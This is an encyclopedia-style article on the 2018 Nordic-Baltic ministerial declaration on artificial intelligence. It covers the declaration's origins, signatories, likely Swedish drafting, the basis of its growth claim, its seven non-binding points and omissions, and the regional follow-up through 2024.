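# The 2018 Nordic-Baltic ministerial declaration on artificial intelligence

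## How the declaration came about and who signed it

"AI in the Nordic-Baltic region" is a one-page declaration on artificial intelligence (AI) that representatives of ten governments signed in Stockholm on 14 May 2018. The governments were those of eight states (Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Sweden) and those of the Faroe Islands and Åland. The signatories set one aim, that AI should serve humans better, and agreed to collaborate on seven points, including access to data and the avoidance of unnecessary regulation. The text is short because it relies on older agreements and existing institutions.

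The most important of these is the Nordic Council of Ministers, through which the governments of Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden cooperate. (The Nordic Council, without "of Ministers", is a separate body where members of parliament meet.) The Council of Ministers is a set of councils, one for each field of policy. Its presidency passes to another country every January; Norway held it in 2017 and Sweden in 2018. Three autonomous territories also take part: the Faroe Islands and Greenland, which belong to the Kingdom of Denmark, and Åland, which belongs to Finland. The Baltic states are not members, but they sit in MR-DIGITAL, the council for digitalisation, which the Nordic governments set up in 2017 with a temporary mandate. The declaration came out of one of MR-DIGITAL's meetings.

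The Digital Single Market was the EU's programme at the time for removing barriers to digital trade, services and data between member states. Six of the eight states belong to the EU and help make its digital law. Norway and Iceland are outside the EU but apply much of its market law through the European Economic Area (EEA), without a vote on it.

### The 2017 declaration

The Nordic and Baltic ministers responsible for digitalisation first met on 25 April 2017, at a conference in Oslo called Digital North. Norway was the host, and Bakke-Jensen (2017), in *Opening Address at Digital North*, thanked the Nordic Council of Ministers, its innovation agency Nordic Innovation and the Norwegian local government ministry for making the conference possible. The ministers adopted a text which Nordic Council of Ministers' *The Nordic-Baltic region* reproduces in full, and which has three goals:

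- a common area for cross-border digital services in the public sector, so that, for example, people could use their national identity number and electronic identification in a neighbouring country;
- more competitive companies, through test beds, 5G mobile networks, help for small firms and rules flexible enough to let new services in;
- a better-working digital single market within the region.

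Artificial intelligence does not come up anywhere in it.

Under the third goal, the ministers agreed to strengthen the region's voice in the EU and the EEA by exchanging ideas and analysis on selected issues, "with a particular focus on the early legislative phase". They did not explain this focus, but the reason is probably that a proposal is easier to change before positions are settled. Norway and Iceland also have no vote on the final legislation, so most of their influence has to come in the early phase.

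The ministers also asked for a follow-up plan. The Secretary General of the Nordic Council of Ministers was to help identify projects, and the Council was to propose how to organise the work, with different countries leading on different issues. Chaffey (2017), a Norwegian state secretary who signed the AI declaration a year later, wrote on his blog that the text was much more concrete than what often comes out of international meetings. He also thought that passing resolutions was not enough, and that the hard part would be turning this one into joint projects.

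In *Redegørelse af 15/3 19 om det nordiske samarbejde 2019*, a report to the Danish parliament, Denmark's minister for Nordic cooperation, Kjer Hansen (2019), describes MR-DIGITAL as part of the follow-up to the April declaration. The report dates its creation to 22 June 2017 and its mandate to 2017–2020, while the Swedish government gives the mandate as 2018–2020. The difference may only reflect when the work got going, since the first meeting took place on 8 December 2017. A notice of that meeting, NordenBladet's *Minister Anne Berner attends a meeting on digitalisation in Oslo* (2017), lists electronic identification, 5G and a decision on future priorities on the programme, but does not mention AI.

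Less than a year later, AI was one of three priorities, alongside electronic identification and 5G, that Berner, Finland's minister for Nordic cooperation, presented to the Nordic Council on 31 October 2018. She traced the commitment on AI to the ministers' decision in May. AI therefore seems to have moved up the agenda between December 2017 and May 2018. Sweden took over the presidency during that period, so it is the obvious candidate for having moved AI up, but no public record shows whether it did.

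### The European texts of April 2018

The EU as a whole took up AI in the same months. On 10 April 2018, at Digital Day in Brussels, 24 EU member states and Norway signed *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They agreed to cooperate on building up Europe's AI technology and industry, including better access to public sector data; on dealing with the effects on jobs and education; and on ensuring an adequate legal and ethical framework based on EU fundamental rights. They also agreed to a longer list of commitments, covering research centres, innovation hubs, public procurement and many other subjects, and committed to assessing progress regularly.

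Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Romania did not sign at first. A Commission official quoted in Agence Europe's *Declaration by EU28 and Norway to boost artificial intelligence* attributed the absence of Cyprus, Greece and Romania to procedure, not real opposition. That was probably right, because all four had joined by July, according to the European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way*, the legal scholar Djeffal (2018) called the declaration an informal agreement that hardly anyone had noticed, since Mark Zuckerberg was testifying before the US Senate on the same day. He thought its long-term impact might be far greater than that of the Facebook scandal that led to the hearing.

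The Commission's communication "Artificial Intelligence for Europe", a policy paper and not a law, followed on 25 April. Two weeks earlier the responsible commissioner, Mariya Gabriel, had told the press that it would have three parts. These closely match the three main topics of the Brussels declaration: capacity, ethics and law, and the labour market. According to a Danish memo in the papers of Folketinget, the country's parliament, the Commission wanted to mobilise more than €500 million of investment in key sectors by 2020. It also planned measures to make data sharing easier and an "AI-on-demand platform" to give smaller firms access to data, computing power and algorithms. The member states were to draw up a coordinated plan with the Commission by the end of the year.

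In Stockholm the signatories welcomed the communication and declared their support for the Brussels declaration, which seven of the ten governments had signed five weeks before. Iceland had not signed it in Brussels and is not among the later joiners on the Commission's list. The Faroe Islands, which are outside both the EU and the EEA, had not signed it either.

Judging by these references, the passage on the communication must have taken its final form between 25 April and 14 May, unless the drafters wrote it before the communication was published. They could have done so, since Agence Europe had already reported 25 April as the likely publication date. The rest of the declaration may be older.

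### The meeting in Stockholm

The Swedish Government's *Nordiskt samarbete 2018* (2019), a yearly report to parliament on Nordic cooperation, gives the fullest public account of the digital ministers' meeting on 14 May 2018. Digitalisation and closer ties with the Baltic states were themes throughout the Swedish presidency. The hosts invited the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to lead a round-table discussion at the meeting. No record exists of what the OECD presented or what anyone replied. The representatives signed the declaration during the meeting. Afterwards they joined the Nordic ministers for sustainable growth at an event with the IT industry, arranged by the telecoms operator Telia Company.

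The date of the industry event is unclear. Just before its account of the 14 May meeting, the Swedish Government's report describes an event on Sunday 13 May 2018, to which IT and telecoms companies had invited the same two groups of ministers. Professor Danica Kragic and Peter Carlsson, chief executive of the battery maker Northvolt, gave talks, and politicians, business people and researchers then held round-table discussions. A separate chapter places the growth ministers' own meeting, where they decided on a Nordic working group for AI, on 15 May and mentions a joint event with the IT industry without dating it separately.

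There seems to have been one industry event, late on 14 May, when the digital ministers were finishing and the growth ministers were about to start, and "13 May" is probably a slip. There may instead have been two events within two days, and no other source settles the question. The date matters a little in judging industry influence, because a meeting on the 13th would have come the day before the signing, and one on the 14th only after it. Even a meeting on the 13th would be weak evidence of influence, because officials normally agree a text of this kind before their ministers arrive.

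On the day, the Swedish hosts presented the outcome as strengthening an existing partnership. In the Swedish government's press release, *Sweden to lead AI cooperation in Nordic-Baltic region*, Peter Eriksson, the Minister for Housing and Digital Development, announced that Sweden would lead the next stage. *The Nordic and Baltic seek to maintain leadership in AI* (2018), a notice from IIIM, an Icelandic research institute for intelligent machines, called the document a "letter of intent". The Swedish report to parliament uses both "declaration" and "declaration of intent".

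### The ten signatories

The signatories describe themselves in the declaration as "ministers responsible for digital development", but four of the ten were ministers and the other six were not. The table lists the rank of each person who signed in Stockholm and of the person who signed the Brussels declaration for the same government in April.

| Government | Stockholm, 14 May 2018 | Brussels, 10 April 2018 |
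|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Head of a government agency | Deputy permanent secretary |
| Estonia | Minister | Government chief information officer |
| Faroe Islands | Programme manager | Did not sign |
| Finland | Minister | State secretary |
| Iceland | Minister | Did not sign |
| Latvia | Official at state-secretary level | State secretary |
| Lithuania | Vice-minister | Vice-minister |
| Norway | State secretary | State secretary |
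| Sweden | Minister | Minister |
| Åland | Head of an IT unit | Did not sign separately from Finland |

Eriksson signed both texts for Sweden, and Elijus Čivilis, the Vice-Minister of Economy, signed both for Lithuania. In Stockholm, Bjarni Benediktsson, the finance minister, signed for Iceland, and Chaffey signed for Norway. The signatories' portfolios included housing, economy and finance because each government assigned the role of "minister responsible for digital development" to whichever ministry suited it. Norway's signatory in April had come from the transport ministry, not from Chaffey's.

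The declaration carried more political weight than the table might suggest. A signature commits a government because the government has authorised it, whatever the signatory's job, and officials often sign declarations like this. Of the 25 people who signed *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, only seven held the title of minister. The rest were mostly deputy ministers, state secretaries, diplomats and senior civil servants. There was also a precedent within the regional cooperation. A deputy state secretary, Edmunds Belskis, signed the 2017 declaration for Latvia, according to The Baltic Course's *Latvia signs declaration about Nordic-Baltic region as a digital frontrunner* (2017). Estonia and Finland sent someone more senior to Stockholm than they had to Brussels.

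The signatories' titles still carry some meaning. A Norwegian state secretary is a political appointee who can stand in for the minister, while a Latvian one is a ministry's top civil servant. The head of an agency or an IT unit can work on a decision back home but cannot promise funding or legislation. No politician signed for Denmark, Latvia, the Faroe Islands or Åland, so no politician there had a personal stake in what happened to the declaration.

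On 23 May, nine days after the Stockholm meeting, the five Nordic prime ministers signed a declaration of intent on 5G and instructed MR-DIGITAL to write and carry out an action plan. AI had no such backing from heads of government at the time. This difference is better evidence of the order of priorities than the absence of a few ministers.

Greenland signed neither the 2017 declaration nor the 2018 one, and neither text gives a reason. In the version published by the Nordic Council of Ministers as *AI in the Nordic-Baltic region*, the 2018 declaration lists ten governments, including Åland, and refers to the earlier declaration as one "we adopted in April 2017". But the 2017 text lists only nine governments, without Åland, and The Baltic Course listed the same nine in its report that day. Judging by these documents, the 2018 wording is wrong about Åland, and there is no public explanation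 for the discrepancy.

### Who wrote the text

No draft, agenda or participant's account of the negotiation has turned up in Swedish, Norwegian, Icelandic, Finnish or Lithuanian. Danish, Estonian, Latvian, Faroese or Åland publications may hold more, but for now there is no known public record of who wrote the declaration. Some of its wording suggests a Swedish origin.

Sweden published its own AI strategy in the month the declaration was signed, according to the European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The strategy's English version, the Swedish Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation's *National approach to artificial intelligence* (2018), says a competitive advantage awaits countries that succeed in "realising the benefits of AI while managing the risks in a responsible manner". The declaration says the same of countries that succeed in "realising the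 benefits of AI, while managing risks responsibly". Both texts then turn to the public sector, which AI is to make more "effective and relevant" in the strategy and more "efficient and relevant" in the declaration. The Swedish original, the ministry's *Nationell inriktning för artificiell intelligens* (2018), uses *effektiv*, which can mean either. The opening lines also nearly match, with both English texts promising "significant benefits in a variety of areas".

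AI Sweden's *Sweden will create a leading international environment for collaboration on AI* (2018), published two days after the signing, opens with a third English version of the sentence, in slightly different words. It describes a centre that Eriksson was launching in Gothenburg. The simplest explanation is that several people translated one Swedish sentence that was circulating in Eriksson's ministry.

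That is decent evidence, but not proof, that Sweden helped draft the preamble. The strategy and the declaration came out so close together that the strategy could have borrowed from a draft of the declaration instead. Both could also have drawn on an earlier paper. A footnote in the Nordic Council of Ministers' web version is weaker evidence. It cites page 16 of a report by the consultancy Accenture as "s.16", an abbreviation that a Scandinavian or Finnish writer would use, but that description fits most of the people involved.

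The Swedish strategy also does not explain everything in the declaration. The points on the Digital Single Market and on working through the Nordic Council of Ministers carry on from the 2017 declaration. The commitment to avoid unnecessary regulation has no counterpart in the strategy, in which the Swedish Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation wanted Sweden to push for standards and regulations "that promote the use of AI and prevent risks". Another government may have asked for the commitment, or Swedish officials may have written it because they expected their audience to want it.

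## What the text says and what it binds anyone to do

The signatories begin with the benefits of AI. In the text that the Nordic Council of Ministers published, they expect gains from using "today's technology and know-how", and later from tools that are more advanced and easier to use. They add that widespread use of AI can double the economy's growth potential in the long term. They say less about risk, writing that using AI well will require "awareness and consideration of ethical and other risks" without naming any. The Swedish Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation was more specific in its strategy of the same month, listing biased or manipulated data, lack of transparency, misuse and hostile use, and warning of discrimination, financial damage and harm to democracy.

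In a footnote, the signatories define AI as both the intelligence attributed to a computer system and the research field that tries to build such systems. They also describe it as a collection of technologies that let machines "perceive, learn and make decisions similar to human abilities". The definition is circular because it relies on the word "intelligence" without explaining it. The description is more useful but leaves borderline cases open, such as a tax authority's program that makes decisions by applying fixed rules but does not learn. Vinnova's *Artificial intelligence in Swedish business and society* (2018), a report by Sweden's innovation agency, has a similar definition and acknowledges that no clear-cut one exists. The loose wording does little harm in the declaration, which creates no legal duties and so doesn't need to settle who has to comply, as a definition in a law would.

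The declaration's single aim is to "develop and promote the use of artificial intelligence to serve humans better". This aim appears under the heading of making the region "digitally leading", so the signatories evidently saw service to people and competitiveness as going together, though they set no measure for either.

### The growth claim

The claim about doubling comes from the Accenture report, which dates from 2016. Purdy and Daugherty, in *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, compared two scenarios for 12 rich countries in 2035: a baseline without AI, and one in which the economy has absorbed it. They built the AI scenario in several steps:

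- They adapted a growth model by the economist Robin Hanson, treating labour as a range of tasks that either a person or a machine can do.
- They estimated the share of tasks open to machines from a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne on which jobs computers could take over, and adjusted it for each country's mix of industries and occupations.
- They assumed that AI would reach half of its technical potential by 2035 and that total employment would stay constant in the long run.
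- They scaled the result by each country's capacity to absorb new technology, using an index of factors such as digital infrastructure, regulation and investment.

In Accenture's AI scenario, Finland's economy grows by 4.1 per cent a year and Sweden's by 3.6 per cent, about double the baseline in both. According to the country supplement to Accenture's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, Finland's economy would be 36 per cent larger in 2035 than without AI, and Sweden's 37 per cent larger. The headline of Accenture's 2016 press release, *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate*, extends the doubling to all 12 countries, but British growth in the same release rises only from 2.5 to 3.9 per cent.

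Most of the projected gain depends on treating AI as an additional factor of production, in effect a new workforce. Economists usually treat a new technology as something that makes labour and capital more productive. For the United States, the usual treatment adds $897 billion to output in 2035, and Purdy and Daugherty's treatment adds another $7,408 billion, about nine tenths of the total gain. The Finnish and Swedish gains divide in almost the same proportion.

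Finland and Sweden were also the only signatory states in the sample. The other six had no figure, and their capacity to absorb AI may have been quite different. Accenture sells advice on adopting technology, which gave it a reason to favour a large number. The scenario is still somewhat useful as a description of what might follow if machines took over half the work they technically could and displaced workers found other jobs, but it is not a forecast. Frontier Economics, which supplied modelling for the report, wrote in *The scope and potential economic impact of artificial intelligence* that the doubling required investment, adequate institutions, a solid research base and flexible organisations. The signatories cited the doubling without these conditions, apart from "widespread use".

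Recent estimates are mostly lower. In *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's board, presented scenarios by the bank's staff for the euro area, which includes Finland and the three Baltic states. In these scenarios, AI adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth if adoption is slow, and 0.3 to 0.4 points if it is fast. The 2016 projections for Finland and Sweden imply nearly two extra points of growth a year, five to ten times as much, although the two sources measure slightly different things.

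The central bank's scenarios may be too low. Its staff assumed that AI raises productivity by 40 per cent on the tasks it affects, an average from the literature, and models have improved since many of those experiments. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) extrapolates from the gains that people made with successively larger models. It assumes an average boost of 175 per cent on a fifth of all tasks and projects that productivity will rise by about 20 per cent over ten years, or a little under 2 per cent a year, which is close to Accenture's figure. So the doubling could still happen, but the signatories had little evidence for it in 2018 and none specific to most of their countries.

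### The seven points

The seven points follow the words "We will collaborate on". Unless otherwise noted, the examples below are illustrations, not projects the signatories named.

The ministers want better training opportunities so that more authorities, companies and organisations can use AI. A government might, for example, pay for a course that teaches municipal planners to check the output of a program that sorts building applications. In Sweden, Vinnova found that AI specialists were hard to recruit, that many smaller firms lacked resources and skills, and that universities had weak incentives to offer flexible courses to people already in work.

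The declaration's point on data concerns access, so that AI can provide "better service to citizens and businesses in our region". Much of the work would fall to public authorities, which hold a lot of the data. For example, the Finnish, Swedish and Norwegian road authorities could pool their measurements so that one model predicts ice on roads in all three countries. Eriksson's new centre in Gothenburg, which AI Sweden called a "Data Factory & Arena", was an actual project with a similar aim, but it was national.

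Ethical guidelines are to cover "when and how" to use AI, so they could rule out some uses. For example, a guideline might let a welfare office use AI to sort benefit claims, but not to reject a claim before a person has read it. This would protect claimants and make clear to the office what is allowed. The signatories call for "transparent guidelines", which is different from calling for transparent AI. The Swedish Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation wanted the algorithms themselves to be transparent and comprehensible, and the signatories may have meant that too.

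The declaration's technical objective is for infrastructure, hardware, software and data to follow common standards. These should allow interoperability (different systems can use each other's data) and portability (a customer can move data or software elsewhere), as well as privacy, security, trust and usability. For example, a Latvian hospital could connect a Danish firm's image-reading program to its own records and change supplier later without starting again. Buyers and small suppliers would gain most. Specialised bodies produce most technical standards, with industry experts doing much of the drafting, so governments would have to work through those bodies or through their own purchasing.

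The signatories also want AI to have a "prominent place" in discussing and carrying out initiatives within the Digital Single Market. They are asking themselves to raise the subject in Brussels, without specifying what they should argue for. They might, for example, ask the Commission to consider AI developers when it drafts rules on reusing public data. The Swedish government later used almost the same words as the declaration in a memo to the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, about the EU's coordinated plan on AI.

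The governments set themselves the aim of "avoiding unnecessary regulation", which most directly benefits companies that develop or use AI. An easy case would be not requiring a licence for software that helps a shop predict how much milk to order. Harder cases depend on what "unnecessary" means.

The last point is to use the structure of the Nordic Council of Ministers to ease collaboration "in relevant policy areas". Officials who already meet about health or energy could put AI on their agenda without creating a new body. This is practical, but it suits the Nordic governments better than the Baltic ones, which are not members of the Council.

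### Who acts, by when and with what money

A commitment is easier to follow up if it specifies who acts, what they deliver, the deadline, the funding, and who checks that it is done. The table shows which of these five details each point specifies.

| Point | Who acts | What they deliver | By when | With what money | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | All signatories | Better opportunities, no programme or number | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
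| Data | All signatories | Better access, no datasets named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ethical guidelines | All signatories | Guidelines, standards, principles and values | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Technical standards | All signatories | An objective, no standard named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Digital Single Market | All signatories | A prominent place for AI, no common position | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
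| Regulation | All signatories | Restraint, no test for what is unnecessary | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nordic Council of Ministers | All signatories, through its structure | Easier collaboration, no body or task named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The guidelines are the closest thing in the declaration to a product someone could ask to see, but either four national sets or one joint set would satisfy the wording. Sweden's leading role appears only in the press release, where Eriksson promised to move the work forward and propose "necessary measures".

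A short declaration can be more specific than this one. The European Blockchain Partnership's *Declaration on European Partnership on Blockchain* (2018) committed each signatory to designating a representative to work with the Commission, and the group was to identify a first set of public services by September 2018. The Nordic and Baltic ministers had also been more specific in 2017, when they asked for a follow-up plan and lead countries. That text, which the Nordic Council of Ministers reproduces, named specific obstacles, such as unjustified rules on where companies must store data. The 2018 signatories may have thought that MR-DIGITAL made a new plan unnecessary, but they could have given it the task in one sentence.

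### Legal status

In the declaration, governments "support" objectives and say they "will collaborate". The text has no clause on ratification, withdrawal or disputes, and no duty precise enough for a court to enforce. Its last line, "This Declaration shall come into effect on the date of signature", resembles treaty language, and some treaties do take effect on signature. But the line sets only the date the text took effect, 14 May, and a treaty also requires that states intend to bind themselves under international law.

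The OECD's online catalogue of AI policies also labels the declaration "Non-binding" in its entry, *Declaration on AI in the Nordic-baltic Region* (2025). A national contact point added the entry on 9 July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it the same day. The label is a cataloguer's classification, not a legal ruling, but nothing in the declaration contradicts it. The entry also lists the declaration's status as "Active", which is weak evidence that anyone was still working on it in 2025.

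A government can ignore the declaration without breaking any rule, but there is a good case for non-binding texts like this. A binding agreement on such a new subject would probably have taken years, and some governments might have stayed out. Ten governments could agree on this one without putting it to their parliaments, and they finished it within three weeks of the Commission's communication. Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands took part on the same footing as the EU members, which they cannot do in EU lawmaking. Officials could also cite the declaration when asking for time or a travel budget to work with a neighbouring country.

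### Where the points conflict

More access to data can mean less privacy. If Finnish and Estonian hospitals pooled patient records to train a program to recognise a rare disease, more detailed records would help the program learn more but also make patients easier to identify. Vinnova reported that data rules, often linked to privacy, considerably restricted many uses of AI, and wrote that such rules must strike a balance, an idea also found in the Swedish strategy. The declaration mentions privacy only as something that technical standards should enable, and its point on data sets no privacy limit. This omission mattered less in practice because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply eleven days after the signing and overrode anything the ministers might have preferred.

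Common standards can also conflict with the wish for less regulation. Voluntary standards are compatible with that wish, and governments may even prefer standards and ethical guidelines to law. But when a large supplier ignores a standard because it gains from keeping its customers locked in, governments have to choose between enforcing portability and limiting regulation. The declaration does not rank these two goals.

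The word "unnecessary" made agreement easy, since nobody supports regulation they consider unnecessary. It leaves open who decides what is unnecessary, whether a harm must already have occurred, and whether the burden of proof lies with those who want a rule or those who oppose it. The only reason the signatories give for restraint is that the field "is under rapid development". That is a fair reason to avoid detailed technical rules, which become outdated quickly, but a weaker argument against rules in general, because a fast-moving technology can also cause harm before lawmakers react.

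Purdy and Daugherty, the declaration's source for its growth claim, supported rules in some cases. They thought a 1967 New York law that made drivers keep one hand on the wheel might hold back automatic steering. But they also wrote that doctors avoided AI diagnosis for fear of malpractice claims, and that cases like this called for new regulation. By that reasoning, a liability rule could be necessary because it helps AI to spread.

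Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Productivity in Europe*, calculated that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could together reduce Europe's productivity gains from AI by over 30 per cent if they halved exposure to AI in the tasks, occupations and sectors they affect. The halving is an assumption of the calculation. The estimate also covers only productivity, so it can't be used to determine which rules are unnecessary without considering what they prevent.

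The signatories supported an adequate legal and ethical framework through the Brussels declaration and opposed unnecessary regulation in their own text. A government could therefore have signed in good conscience whether or not it wanted an AI law.

### The press release

The Swedish Government's press release lists only four of the declaration's seven points: skills, data, ethical guidelines and technical standards. It omits the points on the Digital Single Market, unnecessary regulation and the Nordic Council of Ministers. The list on the government's website seems complete, since it has an "and" before the fourth point and a full stop after it. The release also differs from the declaration in smaller ways, promising better service to "the people" of the region rather than "citizens and businesses" and calling for international standards rather than just standards.

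The Swedish hosts' press release left out the point on regulation, the only one on which governments were asked to refrain from something. A press officer probably kept what would interest the public and cut what concerned EU policy and procedure. There is only weak evidence that the hosts were uneasy about the point, even though their own strategy was more favourable to regulation, because the release also left out two points that were unlikely to embarrass anyone.

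### What the text leaves out

The Nordic-Baltic declaration does not mention jobs, which is its hardest omission to explain. In 2017 the ministers had promised to maintain protection for workers' employment conditions as technology changed. The Brussels declaration covers the effects on employment, and Vinnova listed unemployment among the challenges that AI would bring. The Nordic-Baltic declaration refers to employment only indirectly, by supporting the Brussels text, and none of its seven points addresses the subject. It also does not mention data and business monopolies, which are on the same Vinnova list, or cyber-attacks, disinformation and access to computing power, all of which the Swedish strategy covers.

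The Commission had also raised liability, meaning who pays when an AI system causes harm, in the communication that the signatories welcomed, but the digital ministers avoided the subject. A joint position would have helped a company selling, for example, a diagnostic program in several of the countries. It would also have required justice ministries to agree, which could explain the omission.

The omission of military use is easier to explain. Ministers for digitalisation, housing or finance do not set defence policy, and in 2018 some of the signatory states belonged to NATO and others did not. Governments had, however, been discussing autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, and the Swedish strategy called for using the links between civil and defence research.

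The declaration does not address the safety of highly capable systems that might escape human control or do damage on a very large scale, although the signatories expected AI to become "more advanced in more areas of application". This omission was not unusual in May 2018, when the subject had hardly reached governments' agendas. Purdy and Daugherty quoted Elon Musk's warning that AI could become humanity's "biggest existential threat", along with an optimist's view, but did not discuss the matter further. The Swedish strategy deals with safety in self-driving cars and health care, but not in systems of this kind.

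## What the governments did together afterwards, 2018 to 2026

Eriksson promised that Sweden would lead the work on AI and propose measures, and Sweden held the presidency of the Nordic Council of Ministers for another seven months after that. There is little sign that it did so in that time. In its report to parliament on the year, the Swedish Government mentioned the signing of the declaration but no measures that Sweden proposed afterwards. Sweden also launched four projects as president, on subjects such as remote health care, climate-smart transport in cities and building in wood. None had AI as its main subject, though Sweden had probably chosen them before May.

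In March 2019, the Swedish government wrote that in the following years Sweden would keep pushing for cross-border e-government, mutual recognition of electronic identification, and 5G. It did not list AI. Swedish officials may still have led the cooperation in ways too small for a yearly report, such as chairing working meetings.

### AI beside 5G and electronic identification, 2018 to 2020

The most concrete decision of 2018 came from another council, the ministers for sustainable growth, who agreed on 15 May, the day after the signing, to set up a Nordic working group on AI. They had arranged their meeting together with the digital ministers, so they presumably knew about the declaration, and the group fits the declaration's point on working through the Council of Ministers. But it did not include the Baltic states. Ten months later Kjer Hansen told the Danish parliament that the business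 ministers expected to launch an initiative on AI, so most of the work probably still lay ahead. Neither she nor the Swedish government described the group's tasks or results.

The Nordic and Baltic justice ministers also discussed AI in autumn 2018, along with data protection, money laundering and other subjects, according to the Swedish Government. The declaration had called for AI to be taken up in other policy areas, but the justice ministers may have done so without any prompting.

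Neither Kjer Hansen nor Berner named an AI project, although AI was one of MR-DIGITAL's three priorities. In her speech to the Nordic Council in October 2018, Berner announced an action plan for 5G, which the prime ministers were to receive the same day. She also spoke of exchanging experience on AI and working together on its ethical and legal problems, including how to protect people's privacy.

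A year later Iceland's minister for Nordic cooperation, Sigurður Ingi Jóhannsson, gave the Nordic Council another account of the digital work, in which the difference between the three subjects remained.

| | 5G | Electronic identification | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic prime ministers, 2018 | Signed a declaration of intent | Made it a priority | No equivalent |
| Plan or project, 2018 | MR-DIGITAL's action plan | NOBID, a project to develop cross-border functions | Working group under the growth ministers |
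| Berner's aims, October 2018 | Radio spectrum and test sites for trying out the technology | Use of a national eID with pension funds, job centres, schools and banks across the region | Exchange of experience, joint work on ethical and legal problems |
| Jóhannsson's account, October 2019 | A field for more joint research and innovation | Technical infrastructure almost in place | A field for more joint research and innovation, and a study of municipalities |

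Part of the reason is probably that electronic identification cannot work across borders without cooperation. An Estonian can log in to a Finnish service only if Finland accepts the Estonian identification, and anyone can check whether the login works. A government can introduce AI in its own offices without asking its neighbours, and the declaration set no specific result for officials to aim for. The Nordic and Baltic ministers had also started working on electronic identification a year earlier, in Oslo.

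The study of municipalities is the only finished AI work by MR-DIGITAL that Jóhannsson mentioned. The council carried it out with an analysis and statistics unit. It covered how selected Nordic municipalities used AI, what part AI played in each solution and where it was aimed at services to residents. In a passage about balancing data protection against innovation, he used the study as an example of new technology entering everyday life. His speech shows that the governments gathered some evidence together, but he did not name the municipalities or report any findings.

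### Digital North 2.0

On 1 October 2020 the Nordic and Baltic digital ministers adopted a new declaration, Digital North 2.0, for 2021 to 2024. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Ziemeļvalstu un Baltijas valstu sadarbība ilgtspējīgas digitālas transformācijas jomā* lists the declaration's goals, including green economic growth and a common area for cross-border digital services, built on secure data exchange and electronic identification that works between countries. Jóhannsson had announced the focus on services a year earlier. He had also said that MR-DIGITAL was surveying citizens and companies to find out which services they most needed across borders.

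In 2022 the parliamentarians of the Baltic Assembly, Benelux Parliament and Nordic Council described Digital North 2.0, in their *Joint Statement on Digitalization*, as following the 2017 declaration, the prime ministers' 5G text, the AI declaration and the Council of Ministers' vision for 2030. AI had become one part of a general digital programme. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *The Nordic-Baltic Countries to Strengthen Cooperation on the Digital and Green Transitions* states the aim in similarly broad terms, saying that the region should use advanced technologies and data in an "ambitious, innovative, secure, and ethical manner".

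The merger had an advantage, because MR-DIGITAL's original mandate ran only to 2020 and a separate AI programme might have ended with it. But a government could now meet most of its Digital North goals through electronic identification and data exchange without doing anything about AI. Better data exchange is also of limited help to AI, because a system that lets a Danish tax office look up one Swede's income does not give a developer the thousands of records needed to train a model.

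### Nordic Innovation's programme, 2021 to 2024

Nordic Innovation, the Council of Ministers' innovation agency, did the most substantial work that refers directly to the declaration. In slides on its *AI and Data programme*, Sunnanmark (2022) cited the declaration as the source for the programme's potential and repeated its growth claim. Accenture's scenario thus became part of the case for a public programme. The citation shows that staff knew the declaration and found it useful, but the programme may have existed without it.

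The programme had three parts: finding and publishing valuable datasets, building capabilities, and Nordic Smart Government, an older project on companies' economic data. Sunnanmark described the programme in terms of the Nordic countries only. By 2022 its activities included a survey of each country's strengths by the consultancy EY and a hackathon (a short event where teams build trial solutions), held that March at technical universities and online. The survey's examples of strengths were AI in the public sector for Denmark, education and research for Finland, policy for Iceland, private innovation for Sweden, and for Norway its regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator helps firms test new products.

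Much of the advice that Sunnanmark passed on concerned the declaration's point on data. The consultancy Rambøll and the research institute RISE had recommended in 2020 that the Nordic countries should, among other things:

- find out which public datasets companies most wanted;
- set up a working group on open data standards and formats;
- pay for projects on publishing sensitive data in line with EU data protection law;
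- make it easier for companies to use public data from all the Nordic countries.

The list contains the specifics that the ministers left out in 2018, in enough detail for a civil servant to start work. The Rambøll and RISE report may be connected to the growth ministers' working group, given its subject and date, but Sunnanmark does not link them.

She also listed obstacles: small companies found it especially hard to manage data, leaders understood AI poorly, and many pilot projects never reached regular use. She also noted a "missing connection between ethical requirements and developers". Four years after the ministers had agreed to develop ethical guidelines, the problem was apparently less a lack of principles than the difficulty of applying them when writing software. For example, a programmer told only that an AI system must be fair does not know how many errors it may make for each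 group of users.

Other work from this period shared the declaration's aims but had no clear link to it. NordForsk, the Nordic research funding body, published an overview in 2024 that described the declaration as an early sign of Nordic interest in AI. It then listed many activities but did not trace most of them to the declaration. The activities included a handbook on exchanging data between the Nordic and Baltic countries, with case studies on health services and legal databases, and research projects that applied machine learning to fish farming.

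Two of the health projects on the list, one on patient records and one called FederatedHealth, are relevant to the conflict between access to data and privacy. In a federated network, each hospital normally keeps its own records and the analysis runs there, so a program can learn from patients in several countries without anyone pooling their files. This reduces the privacy risk but does not remove it, because a trained model can sometimes reveal details of the records it learned from.

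### The expert group and the meetings of 2024

In 2023 Nordic Innovation brought together 23 experts to advise on ethical AI. NordForsk listed their draft recommendations: a Nordic AI strategy, a Nordic centre for responsible AI, foundation models (large general-purpose models) for Nordic languages, a skilled workforce, and openness about AI's environmental footprint. In *Urgent call for Nordic collaboration on ethical AI and data management*, Nordic Innovation argued for a joint strategy because four countries had national strategies but the region still lacked a unified approach. This is fairly harsh on the cooperation since 2018, although the experts had a reason to stress the gap because they were arguing for something new.

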